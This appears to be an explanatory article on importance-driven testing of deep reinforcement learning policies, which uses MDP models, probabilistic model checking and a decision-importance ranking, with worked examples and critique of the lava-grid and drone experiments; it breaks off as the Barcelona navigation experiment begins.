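# "Test Where Decisions Matter": importance-driven testing of deep reinforcement learning policies (Pranger, Chockler, Tappler and Könighofer, NeurIPS 2024)

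## The problem of testing a trained policy

Importance-driven testing checks, with few tests, whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves safely. It ranks the situations the agent can meet by how much its choice there can change the probability of staying safe, tests the agent in the top-ranked ones, and calculates what its choices there imply for all the others. Stefan Pranger, Martin Tappler and Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology and Hana Chockler of King's College London introduced the method in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. They posted the paper on arXiv on 12 November 2024, and Pranger presented the peer-reviewed version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver that December.

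### Policies, models and safety objectives

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them.

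One of the paper's test environments illustrates the problem. An agent has to reach a green goal on a 7 × 7 grid without touching the lava. It can face four directions, which gives 49 × 4 = 196 states. The tiles around the lava are slippery. An agent that tries to move forward on a slippery tile succeeds with probability 3/9. Otherwise it slides onto the tile to its left or right, with probability 1/9 each, or onto the tile diagonally ahead to the left or right, with probability 2/9 each. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava.

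A Markov decision process (MDP) expresses such a description mathematically, using a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a distribution over initial states, and a function $P(s, a, s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A deterministic policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$. The grid agent has seven actions, so even this toy world allows $7^{196}$ deterministic policies, a number with 166 digits. Once a policy fixes an action in every state, no choices remain, and the resulting random process is called a Markov chain.

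Safety also needs an exact definition. A safety property, written $\varphi$, is a statement in a formal logic that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never enters the lava". On slippery ground, such a statement holds only with some probability, so the tester adds a threshold $\delta$, the lowest acceptable probability. The property and threshold together form a safety objective. A policy satisfies the objective from a state $s$ within $n$ steps if $\varphi$ holds over those steps with probability at least $\delta$, where $n$ may be infinite. In the lava grid, the threshold is 1, which allows no risk. For a drone that has to fly between buildings in wind, Pranger and colleagues set it at 0.95.

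Whether a policy is safe depends on the state it starts from, so the same policy can be safe from one corner of the grid and unsafe from another. For example, an agent might be on a slippery tile with lava along its left side, both beside it and diagonally ahead. A step forward then ends in the lava with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. A policy that takes this step fails the objective in that state and in every earlier state from which the policy might lead the agent there.

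Probabilistic model checking computes these probabilities from the MDP, without sending the agent through the grid. For a fixed policy the calculation works backwards from the end. Let $p(s, n)$ be the probability of staying out of the lava for $n$ steps from $s$. It is 0 if $s$ is lava, and with no steps left it is 1 everywhere else. For all other cases

$$p(s, n) = \sum_{s' \in S} P(s, \pi(s), s') \cdot p(s', n-1).$$

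The checker applies the formula repeatedly, extending the calculation by one step each time. It can also work without a policy. Picking the safest action in each state instead of $\pi(s)$ gives the highest probability of safety that any policy could achieve from that state, and picking the most dangerous action gives the lowest. The testing method is based on these two probabilities.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes the model checkers PRISM and Storm as efficient and mature, and mentions a third tool, COOL-MC, that checks a trained policy against a property and an MDP. But the formula above contains $\pi(s)$, so to evaluate a particular policy exactly, a checker needs the policy's action in every state that the policy can reach.

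### Why testing settles so little

In the lava grid, a tester can check the policy's action in all 196 states. This gets harder as variables are added, because each one multiplies the number of possible states. An Atari skiing game, the largest environment in the paper, has about 2.2 million states, each consisting of the skier's position, one of eight ski tilts and one of six velocities. Real driving or flying involves far more variables.

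Most testers also run the agent through whole episodes, which takes more computation than asking it for single actions. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) describe the usual setup in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. A test case places the environment in an initial state, the agent acts until the run ends, and a check on the final state determines whether it failed. Each run needs a simulator, and realistic simulators need a lot of computing power. Recordings from real systems can't replace these runs because they seldom contain the unsafe states that testers most want to see. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) conclude in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that exhaustive testing of deep agents is impossible.

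So a tester has to sample, and passed tests are only weak evidence about the states left untested. A neural network policy may steer the agent away from the lava in one cell and straight on in the next. A faulty policy can also pass a test by chance. The bad step described above ends in the lava one time in three, so a single run through that cell passes two times in three.

A high reward also doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that ignores stop signs and earns more reward because it arrives sooner. Reward and safety do tend to go together. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested agents for the video game Super Mario Bros. and found a correlation of −0.7 between how often an agent failed safety tests and how much reward it collected, but this is too weak to certify an agent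 as safe.

### Earlier approaches

Researchers first responded by borrowing from software testing. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs to make it fail. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied fuzzing to trained policies, using initial states as the inputs. The tool draws initial states at random, runs the policy from each, then alters them slightly. It keeps an altered state for further use if the run from it earned less reward than before or passed through a sequence of states unlike those already seen. In twelve-hour campaigns, it found 598 state sequences that ended in a crash in five models, including a driving system and a network for avoiding aircraft collisions.

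The tool's second rule, a preference for novelty, was its counterpart to coverage, the software testing term for how much of a program the tests have exercised. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original code, rebuilt the tool and tried it on seven tasks. In most cases, the tool found more faults without the novelty rule.

A larger comparison shows how much a fuzzer can miss. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five fuzzers and plain random testing for twelve hours each on three tasks. On the task where a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground, an updated MDPFuzz found on average 11,945 distinct crashes in about 359,000 runs, and random testing found 8,026 in about 445,000. Yet the starting states from which the tools produced crashes hardly overlapped. Even after hundreds of thousands of runs, one tool had missed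 many failures that another could find, so a campaign that finds no failures is weak evidence that the policy has none. A more efficient search can find failures with less effort, but it still doesn't prove that a policy has none when it finds none. Lin (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reduced the testing effort by more than half compared with random testing, and with more varied test cases.

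Search-based testing is a more deliberate way to look for failures. STARLA, a tool built by Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and mutate recorded runs, guided by a machine learning model that predicts which runs will contain a fault. On two standard control problems, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing did with the same number of runs.

Tappler and Könighofer had worked on this kind of testing before co-writing "Test Where Decisions Matter". In their Super Mario study, Tappler and colleagues first searched for any route that completes the level, backtracking whenever the search hit an unsafe state. They call the points on the route where the search had to turn back boundary states. One wrong action in a boundary state can lead to a position where no policy can keep the agent safe. The tests put the agent at or near these states and let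 it play for 40 steps. Every agent violated safety in at least one test. The agent with the most actions to choose from failed about 38% of the basic tests, and the one with only two moves failed 10%.

This search-based method already reflects the idea of testing where a mistake would have serious consequences. But it finds boundary states only along the one route its search produced, and it does not measure how much is at stake in each. Pranger and colleagues accept that fuzzing and search-based testing are effective at revealing unsafe behaviour, but object that these methods offer no assurance when the tests pass, because they have no proper notion of coverage.

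Off-policy evaluation grew out of a different need, to judge a new policy before running it. The evaluator uses data from an older policy to estimate how much reward the new one would earn. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a recommender system, where a firm compares candidate policies using records of what its current policy showed to users. Because the old policy chose its actions differently, the estimate has to correct for this, for instance by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) observed that the general methods of the time had either uncontrolled bias or high variance, and constructed an unbiased estimator that can have much lower variance.

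Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, link the growth of off-policy evaluation to interest in safety-critical uses. Such evaluation estimates average reward but gives no guarantee about each state. If the old policy always kept well away from the lava, its records contain no evidence about what happens when a new policy walks along the edge.

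Importance-driven testing builds most directly on *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler, Sun and Kroening, NeurIPS 2021). They conjectured that most of a policy's decisions are no better than a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. To find the decisions that do matter, they ran the policy many times. Whenever a run reached a new state, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether the agent would take the default action each time it visited that state during the run. Each run passed or failed a test, such as collecting more than a given reward. For every state, they counted passing and failing runs, separately for runs that kept the policy's action there and runs that replaced it. They combined these four counts into a score using formulas from fault localisation, a debugging technique that finds suspicious lines of a program by comparing failed and successful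 executions. A state ranks high if replacing the policy's action there tends to make the run fail.

Nobody can compute the true ranking for a large environment, so Pouget and colleagues checked theirs indirectly. They kept the policy's own actions only in the top-ranked states, used the default everywhere else, and measured how many states they had to keep to recover 90% of the original performance. They needed 21% of the states in Pong, compared with 79% under a random ranking, and 10% in Breakout, compared with 100%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the important states can also be the ones that the agent visits most. In Demon Attack 20% of the states were enough, but the agent spent 98% of its steps in them. In six of the 23 Atari games, the simplified policies never reached 90%. Pouget and colleagues attribute the difficulty in large environments to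 states that never came up in the disturbed runs, because their procedure gives every such state the lowest possible score.

Ranking rarely visited states low by default may be tolerable for explaining a policy, but it is bad for safety testing because some of those states may be dangerous. Pranger and colleagues kept the aim of the 2021 paper but replaced its statistics with a ranking computed from an MDP of the environment, so every modelled state gets a score, even if no run has visited it. They compare the best available action with the worst, rather than the policy's action with a default, and the first round of ranking needs no information about the policy. In the lava grid, a state at the edge of the lava ranks high before the agent has moved.

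### What the method needs

The method takes three inputs. The first, and by far the hardest to supply, is a finite model of the environment, an MDP with all its states, actions and probabilities. A fuzzer needs only a simulator to run the policy in, while this method also needs the probabilities behind the simulator. Any guarantee holds only for the model, so a proof does not carry over to real tiles that are more slippery than the modelled ones. Tappler and colleagues had themselves raised the point in 2022 about methods that enforce safety while an agent runs, writing that these typically need a complete and faithful model of the environment, which often does not exist.

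The second input is the safety property, written in formal logic, with its threshold. The property is easy to write for hazards such as lava or collisions. It is harder to write for requirements that people can recognise but not define, and the method does not help with those.

The third is the policy, which may be a black box because the tester only queries it for its action in a given state. The policy must be deterministic, and its action may depend only on the present state. One query therefore shows what the policy always does in that state, and the tester can remove all the other actions there from the model. If the policy chose at random, a query would return only one sample from its distribution, and the tester might remove actions that the policy sometimes takes. Zolfagharian and colleagues also assume a deterministic policy for STARLA, arguing that randomised actions are unacceptable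 in many applications, especially safety-critical ones. Pranger and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and plan to extend the method to policies that act at random.

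## How the algorithm works and what it proves

The algorithm starts with the full model of the environment. In each round, it removes the actions that the policy turns out not to take, and a model checker computes the best and worst safety the policy could still have from every state. Testing stops when these two values are close enough in every state.

### One round, step by step

The tester supplies the model, the policy and the safety objective, and chooses the number $m$ of states to query per round and the largest acceptable gap $\varepsilon$ between the two figures. For the lava grid, Pranger and colleagues used $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

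A round begins with the two estimates. Let $\Pi$ be the set of deterministic policies that the current model still allows, and let $P_\sigma(s, n)$ be the probability that a policy $\sigma$ stays safe for $n$ steps from state $s$. Then

$$e_{opt}(s, n) = \max_{\sigma \in \Pi} P_\sigma(s, n), \qquad e_{pes}(s, n) = \min_{\sigma \in \Pi} P_\sigma(s, n).$$

The optimistic estimate $e_{opt}$ is the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the safest possible decision in every untested state, and the pessimistic estimate $e_{pes}$ is the probability if it makes the least safe one. Both estimates use the policy's own action in states the tester has already queried.

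The algorithm then sorts the states. With $\delta$ as the lowest acceptable probability, a state is safe if $e_{pes}(s, n) \geq \delta$ and failing if $e_{opt}(s, n) < \delta$. All other states remain undetermined. The algorithm stops when the two estimates differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every state. A tester can instead set a total budget of queries.

Otherwise the algorithm ranks the states. It first calculates how safe the agent could still be after taking a particular action $a$:

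$$e_{opt}(s, a, n) = \sum_{s' \in S} P(s, a, s') \cdot e_{opt}(s', n-1).$$

The importance rank of a state is the largest difference between two of its actions:

$$rank(s, n) = \max_{a, a' \in A} \big( e_{opt}(s, a, n) - e_{opt}(s, a', n) \big).$$

The tester queries the policy for its action in the $m$ highest-ranked states, and the algorithm deletes all other actions in those states by setting their transition probabilities to 0. The next round starts with this smaller model. The maximum in the rank has to ignore deleted actions, because otherwise they would count as actions with no chance of safety and the states already queried would return to the top of the ranking.

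Earlier work used scores of this form. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied how one agent can teach another to play Pac-Man with a limited amount of advice. They describe an earlier rule, Importance Advising, under which the teacher gives advice only if its best and worst actions differ enough in Q-value, the total reward it expects after an action. HIGHLIGHTS, a baseline in *From Actions to Words* (2025), uses the same difference to choose scenes for a summary of an agent's behaviour. Pranger and colleagues use calculated probabilities of safety instead of learned estimates of reward.

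The rank shares a weakness with the older scores. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that a teacher's Q-values are correct only if the student then follows the teacher's policy, which it usually doesn't. The rank similarly assumes that the safest possible decisions follow each action, so a state can rank low even though one of its actions leads to a state where the policy will fail. The algorithm deals with this by ranking the states again in every round.

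Most of the computation in a round goes into the estimates. Pranger and colleagues say these take $O(poly(size(M)) \cdot n)$ time, which grows linearly with the number of steps and polynomially with the size of the model. Sorting the states takes $O(|S| \log |S|)$ and deleting actions takes $O(|S| \cdot |A|)$. The time a query takes depends on the neural network.

The first of these expressions has no finite value when $n$ is infinite, as it is for the lava grid. For that case, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, but often performs worse than other methods above a few thousand states. Model checkers mostly use value iteration instead, which applies the backwards formula for $p(s, n)$ repeatedly until the values converge. Value iteration scales much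 better, but it still runs out of time or memory on systems with more than a few million states.

### A worked example

In an example model, the agent has a choice of actions in three states, A, B and C. From A, "short" leads to B and "long" leads to C. From B, "forward" reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and lava with probability 0.3, while "back off" leads to C. From C, "careful" always reaches the goal, while "rash" reaches the goal or lava with probability 0.5 each. The agent stays at the goal after reaching it. The threshold is 0.9, there is no limit on steps, and the tester queries one state per round.

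Before any query, the best possible policy is perfectly safe from all three states, because it can always get to C and be careful. The worst policy gets to C and is rash, so it survives with probability 0.5. All three states are undetermined. In C, the two actions lead to probabilities of 1 and 0.5, so its rank is 0.5. In B, "forward" gives 0.7 and "back off" still allows 1, so its rank is 0.3. A has rank 0, because a policy that makes no mistakes later is safe on either route.

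The tester therefore queries C first, then B. The table gives the range from the pessimistic to the optimistic estimate, or a single number where the two are equal.

| What the tester knows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Careful in C | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 |
| Careful in C, backs off in B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful in C, goes forward in B | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
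| Rash in C | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the policy is careful in C and backs off in B, the pessimistic estimate for A rises to 1 because both routes from A are now safe. Two queries have then proved all three states safe, without querying the policy in A.

If the policy goes forward in B, B fails because 0.7 is below 0.9. "Short" now leads to a state with a probability of 0.7 and "long" to one with a probability of 1, so A's rank rises from 0 to 0.3. The tester queries A next. In a larger model, the states that lead to A could then rise in rank too, so the search moves backwards from the hazard until it reaches states from which the policy avoids the danger. Pranger and colleagues suggest using this in debugging to trace the edge of the region where a policy is unsafe.

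The last row shows that one query can also establish that all three states fail, because if the policy is rash in C, even the best decisions elsewhere give no more than 0.7. The algorithm as written would still continue, since its stopping rule depends on the gap between the estimates, which is still 0.2 in A and B, and not on whether any state is undetermined. A tester who only wants verdicts could stop earlier.

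With $m = 2$, the tester in this case would have queried B and C together, even though it didn't need to query B to reach a verdict on it. Larger batches take fewer rounds of model checking, but the tester has to choose every state in a batch before seeing any of that batch's answers.

### Why the guarantee holds

The algorithm deletes only actions that the policy does not take, so the policy under test, $\pi$, always remains one of the policies in $\Pi$. Its true probability of staying safe can't be lower than the minimum over $\Pi$ or higher than the maximum:

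$$e_{pes}(s, n) \leq P_\pi(s, n) \leq e_{opt}(s, n).$$

If the pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold, the policy satisfies the objective from that state, whatever it does in unqueried states. If the optimistic estimate is below the threshold, the policy violates the objective. Both conclusions are proofs about the model, with no sampling error. They do not extend to the variant that clusters similar states and queries only some in each cluster, because it assumes that the policy behaves similarly in the rest.

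The estimates can only move towards each other, because each deletion leaves $\Pi$ the same or makes it smaller, and the maximum over a smaller set can't be higher, nor the minimum lower. Once the pessimistic estimate for a state has reached 0.9, for example, no later answer can lower it. Verdicts are therefore final, and a tester who runs out of budget halfway keeps all the results so far.

This reasoning assumes that the model checker computes values correctly. That is harder when there is no limit on steps, because value iteration then only approaches the true value. Brázdil and colleagues write that until about a decade ago, popular model checkers had no sound rule for when to stop iterating and could return results far from the correct ones. Stopping too early underestimates the chance of ever reaching lava and so overestimates safety, which the pessimistic estimate must not do. Newer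 methods bound the value from both sides and stop when the bounds are close. A strict guarantee needs one of these methods or an exact solution.

Theorem 1, the only theorem in the paper, states that the algorithm terminates. The proof sketch relies on the fact that once every state has a single action left, the model is a Markov chain that describes the policy completely, so the best and worst cases are the same and the gap is 0. The sketch doesn't show that testing gets that far, but this is easy to add for most cases. A queried state has only one action left, so its rank is 0. As long as some unqueried state has a positive rank, each round includes at least one new state, and a finite model runs out of new states after at most $|S|$ rounds. If all the unqueried states also have rank 0 but the estimates still differ, the algorithm must choose new states when ranks are tied, or it could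 query the same ones forever. It also needs $\varepsilon$ to be greater than 0, because it stops only when the gap is strictly smaller than $\varepsilon$.

The algorithm can stop while some states are still undetermined. With a threshold of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, this could happen to a state with estimates of 0.88 and 0.92. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this less likely but may take more queries.

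The paper's text and pseudocode also differ on estimates that equal the threshold. A state is unsafe if $e_{opt} \leq \delta$ in the text, but only if $e_{opt} < \delta$ in the pseudocode. The pseudocode is right, because by definition a policy satisfies an objective if its probability is at least $\delta$. The difference matters most in the lava grid, where the threshold is 1. No probability is greater than 1, so the rule in the text would mark every state as unsafe, even those the pessimistic estimate has proved safe.

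### When a rank of 0 makes a query unnecessary

In the lava grid, Pranger and colleagues did not query states whose rank was close to 0. Skipping states whose rank is exactly 0 provably loses nothing if the property is "never reach a bad state" and the number of steps is unlimited. The paper does not include this proof, but it follows from the definitions.

Suppose that all untested states have rank 0. The tested ones have rank 0 as well, since they have only one action. Let $v(s) = 1 - e_{opt}(s)$ be the lowest possible risk of ever reaching a bad state from $s$. A rank of 0 means that every remaining action in $s$ leads to the same lowest risk, so for each of them

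$$\sum_{s' \in S} P(s, a, s') \cdot v(s') = v(s).$$

The highest possible risk, $w$, is 1 in bad states and elsewhere satisfies

$$w(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s, a, s') \cdot w(s').$$

All actions in a state give the same value for $v$, so taking the maximum over them changes nothing and $v$ solves this equation too. The equation can have several solutions, but Brázdil and colleagues state that the highest probability of reaching a set of states is always its smallest solution. The highest risk is therefore no greater than $v$, which is the lowest risk, so the two are equal. Every untested choice is then equally safe, and the estimates coincide everywhere.

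So as long as the estimates differ anywhere, some untested state has a positive rank. The tester therefore never has to query a state of rank 0, and the tie in the termination argument can't arise for this kind of property. But the estimates are guaranteed to agree everywhere only when all the untested states have rank 0 at the same time. In the example, A started at rank 0 while B and C did not, and A's estimates were far apart.

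A rank close to 0 is not enough for a proof. For example, in some state "leave" might go straight to the goal, while "linger" ends in lava with probability 0.001 and otherwise keeps the agent where it is. The rank is only 0.001, because an agent that lingers once can still leave on the next step. But an agent that always lingers will eventually fall into the lava, so the pessimistic estimate is 0 and the optimistic one is 1. Not testing such a state can't produce a false proof, because the two estimates still differ, but testing could end with the state unresolved.

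The argument also fails if the number of steps is limited. For example, one path from a state might reach lava in two steps and another in three. Over three steps both are fatal, so the state has rank 0. But an agent that arrives there after one step has only two left, and the longer path is safe within that limit. The estimates for the agent's starting point are then 0 and 1, although every rank over three steps is 0.

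The argument also does not automatically carry over to properties about reaching a goal. If an agent can either wait or walk to the goal, waiting once does not reduce its chance of getting there, because it can still walk later. The rank is therefore 0, yet a policy that always waits never arrives. For goals, the smallest solution of the equation no longer helps, because the tester needs the lowest probability of success instead of the highest probability of failure. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components, which are regions where an agent can remain forever, as the only reason that upper and lower bounds on such probabilities can fail to converge to the same value.

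### Does the ranking choose the best tests?

Pranger and colleagues list "Optimal Test-Case Selection" as one of the method's two main properties, meaning that at any time it evaluates the policy in the states most critical for safety. If "most critical" means ranked highest, this is true by definition. No theorem in the paper shows the much stronger claim that the ranking needs the fewest tests.

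The stronger claim is false. Suppose that at a junction, "slow" always reaches the goal, while "fast" reaches it with probability 0.54 and lava otherwise. From each of ten other states, the agent can go to the junction or cross a ledge that leads to the goal or to lava with equal probability. The ten states have rank 0.5 and the junction has rank 0.46, so the algorithm queries all ten before the junction and uses 11 queries. If the policy goes fast at the junction, a tester who queried the junction first would know that the probability of reaching the goal from any of the ten states is at most 0.54. Their pessimistic estimates are 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, testing would end after one query. If the policy goes slow, both orders take 11 queries, so starting at the junction is never worse in this example.

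The rank doesn't capture this because it measures a decision's effect in the state where it is made, not how many other verdicts depend on it. It also doesn't account for how likely the policy is to choose badly.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves that a greedy rule, which always takes the most promising next step, is near-optimal if returns diminish. This means that a test never becomes more useful as other answers come in. With a fixed number of tests, the rule then achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best strategy could. Importance-driven testing does not meet this condition if progress means closing the gap between the estimates. At the start of the A-B-C example, a query in A would have closed none of the gap, whichever route the policy takes. Once the tester knows that the policy is careful in C and goes forward in B, the same query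 closes a gap of 0.3. Golovin and Krause also show that without diminishing returns, such problems can be extremely hard even to approximate.

Finding the smallest set of tests would be hard even if the whole policy were known. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) considers parts of a Markov chain that are enough to prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal, when everything outside the part counts as failure. It proves that deciding whether there is such a part of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for chains without loops. This becomes a testing problem if every state in the chain is given a second action that leads straight into lava and the policy never takes it. The pessimistic estimate treats each untested state as lava, so the smallest part that proves the bound is also the smallest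 set of queries that proves the starting state safe. Neither paper makes this connection, but it means that no fast ranking can always find the smallest set unless P = NP, so the case for the importance rank has to come from experiments.

### Performance and randomised policies

The same algorithm can test how well a policy does its job. In an appendix, Pranger and colleagues replace the safety property with a reward function $R$, and the threshold with the lowest acceptable expected reward, $\delta_R$. A policy satisfies this performance objective from $s$ if the total reward it can expect within $n$ steps is at least $\delta_R$. The optimistic and pessimistic estimates become the highest and lowest expected totals that the remaining policies could achieve:

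$$e_{opt,R}(s, n) = \max_{\sigma \in \Pi} E_{\sigma,R}(s, n), \qquad e_{pes,R}(s, n) = \min_{\sigma \in \Pi} E_{\sigma,R}(s, n).$$

$E_{\sigma,R}(s, n)$ is the expected total reward for policy $\sigma$. The rank compares expected rewards instead of probabilities, and the stopping gap is now an amount of reward. The rest of the loop stays the same, and the estimates enclose the true value for the same reason as before. In the appendix, an optimistic estimate equal to the threshold again counts as a violation, although the definition there allows equality.

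With rewards, a policy that wanders forever and receives a small penalty at each step has no finite total, so the tester may need to limit the number of steps. The definition also adds up rewards without discounting later ones, while training usually discounts them, so a policy that is best by one measure may not be best by the other. If the waiting agent from the previous section earns a reward for reaching the goal and no penalty for waiting, its state can still have rank 0 even though the best and worst totals differ by the whole reward.

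The restriction to deterministic policies applies to both safety and performance, because a policy that acts at random might not remain in $\Pi$. Suppose a policy chooses "careful" in C 70% of the time and "rash" 30% of the time. Its true probability of staying safe there is $0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.85$, which is below the threshold of 0.9. A single query returns "careful" with probability 0.7, in which case the algorithm deletes "rash" and classifies C as perfectly safe.

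The estimates for untested states would still hold for a policy that chooses actions at random. Brázdil and colleagues note that a deterministic policy can always achieve the highest probability of reaching a set of states, so random choices can't go beyond the best and worst cases when there is no limit on steps. The deletion step would have to change. If the tester can read the policy's exact probabilities, it could replace all the actions in a queried state with a single action that mixes them in those proportions. If the tester can only observe which actions the policy picks, it has to estimate the proportions, and the proof becomes a statistical statement.

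## The experiments and what they show

Pranger and colleagues tested ten policies in four environments, ranging from the 196-state lava grid to an Atari game with about 2.2 million states. They compared importance-driven model-based testing (IMT) with two baselines, MT and RT. MT is the same algorithm but chooses states at random instead of by rank, so comparing it with IMT measures what the ranking adds. RT is random testing without a model. It runs the policy from random states for a limited number of steps and counts the runs that fail, so comparing it with IMT measures the combined effect of the model and the ranking.

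All experiments ran on a single thread of an Intel i5 computer with 16 GB of memory. The code is in Python and uses the model checker Tempest for the estimates. Most reported times are averages over ten runs.

### The lava grid

Pranger and colleagues trained two neural network policies for the grid, each for 500,000 steps. One always started its training runs from the same state, and the other started from states drawn at random from the whole grid.

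For the fixed-start policy, IMT stopped after five rounds and 33 queries. It had proved 145 states safe and 51 failing, with none undetermined. The 51 include states where no policy could be safe, such as those on the lava. For the random-start policy, IMT needed only one round to prove it safe in every state where safety is possible. Varied starting points may explain the difference, but one policy of each kind is too few to tell.

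MT had to query almost all 196 states on average before it reached the same result for the fixed-start policy. This gap probably comes mostly from the states IMT skips, rather than the order in which it queries the rest. The threshold in the grid is 1, so the checker can't prove a state safe while that state has an untested risky action. Every state with a positive rank where the policy is safe therefore needs its own query, whatever the order. MT draws from the whole grid, so it has to continue until it has drawn all of these states. If 33 particular states out of 196 need a query, a random order reaches the last one after $\frac{33}{34} \cdot 197 \approx 191$ queries on average.

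A fairer baseline would choose at random among the states with a positive rank. It might do almost as well as IMT in the grid, except around unsafe states, where one result can settle several others. Pranger and colleagues did not run this baseline, so the grid experiment doesn't show how much of IMT's advantage comes from ranking the important states and how much comes from ignoring the unimportant ones.

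IMT took 12.29 seconds and MT took 25.62. The estimates took only 1.11 seconds for IMT and 3.21 for MT, and the queries took 0.11 and 0.41. The paper does not explain the remaining time, which is 90% of IMT's total, so the twofold speed-up depends heavily on how this program is written.

RT ran the policy for ten steps at a time and found only a few failing states. These failures are conclusive because, with a threshold of 1, a single fall into the lava proves that the starting state violates the objective.

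### Drone navigation

In the second environment, the drone flies between buildings in wind. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) computed its policies without deep reinforcement learning, in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*. They divided the drone's possible positions and velocities into 25,515 regions and used samples of the wind to estimate how likely each action is to carry the drone from one region to another. They then used the model checker PRISM to find the policy with the highest guaranteed chance of success. The policy assigns an action to each region directly, with no neural network.

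Badings and colleagues also designed these policies for a different goal, which was to get the drone to its destination within 64 steps, without entering an unsafe region, with a probability of at least 0.75. Pranger and colleagues tested whether the drone avoids collisions and stays within the boundaries with a probability of at least 0.95. They set no step limit and did not require the drone to reach its destination. A policy can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, if the safe detour takes more than 64 steps, choosing it over a risky short cut does not help meet the first requirement.

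The model has 25,517 states, and IMT queried 500 per round. It classified every state as safe or unsafe for five policies, each computed for a different wind strength. The table shows the number of states where the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed, and the average times from the paper's appendix.

| Noise level | Avoidable unsafe states | IMT (seconds) | MT (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
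| 0.1 | 0 | 269 | 1,793 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 320 | 2,227 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,264 | 2,570 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1,383 | 2,844 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 775 | 2,422 | 4,016 | 1.7 |

The 775 states make up 3% of the model. Finding the 15 states is more impressive, because they make up less than one in a thousand and a tester who sampled states could easily miss them all.

The ranking helps much less in strong wind. Pranger and colleagues don't discuss why, but a likely reason is that stronger gusts can carry the drone into a building from further away, so more decisions affect safety and fewer can be skipped.

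The paper also breaks down the time for one noise level. The main text gives this level as 0.25, but the totals match those for 0.1 in the appendix. IMT spent 73.74 seconds on estimates and MT spent 185.28. IMT was therefore 2.5 times as fast on estimates, compared with 6.7 times overall. Queries took 0.02 seconds for both.

Badings and colleagues have evidence that errors in the model's probabilities matter for the drone. Their own model gives each probability as an interval because they estimate it from a limited number of wind samples. When they used single numbers instead and simulated 10,000 flights under high turbulence, the drone reached its goal safely much less often than the model predicted. IMT as defined uses single numbers, so a state it proves safe at 0.95 could be less safe in the simulator.

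### Why random failures are hard to compare

RT had a budget of 50,000 queries for the drone, with at most three steps per run. It recorded an average of 613 failed runs at noise level 0.75 and 1,120 at level 1.0. These counts are not directly comparable with the 15 and 775 that IMT found, because IMT counts unsafe states rather than failed runs.

The objective permits a collision in up to 5% of flights, so a failed run doesn't prove that its starting state violates the objective. The budget allows at least 16,667 runs. If each run had a 4% chance of a collision, about 667 would fail even though every starting state met the objective within those three steps. Some of RT's failures may also come from states where no policy could be safe, which the table leaves out. But a three-step run misses any later collision.

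A tester needs at least 59 runs of the policy from a state, even if none fails, to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of safety from that state meets a 0.95 threshold. This is because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Testing all 25,517 states this way would take about 1.5 million runs.

Statistical model checking follows this approach. It simulates a model repeatedly to estimate the probability that a property holds, together with the possible error (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023). The review also describes deep statistical model checking, a 2022 version in which a neural network policy chooses the actions during simulation. Like IMT, this version needs a formal model, so it would have been a more informative baseline than RT.

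There are also stronger methods that don't use a model, such as Lin's, which needed less than half the effort of random testing. Pranger and colleagues didn't compare IMT with any such method, fuzzer or search-based tool, so their results can't show whether it finds failures faster than the best of these tools.

### Navigation in Barcelona

The third experiment tests performance instead of safety. An agent has to drive to the Sagrada Família through a 426-state model of part of Barcelona that includes one-way streets. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving and loses 0.01 per step. Pranger and colleagues trained two neural network policies, both from random starting states, and queried 15 states per round.

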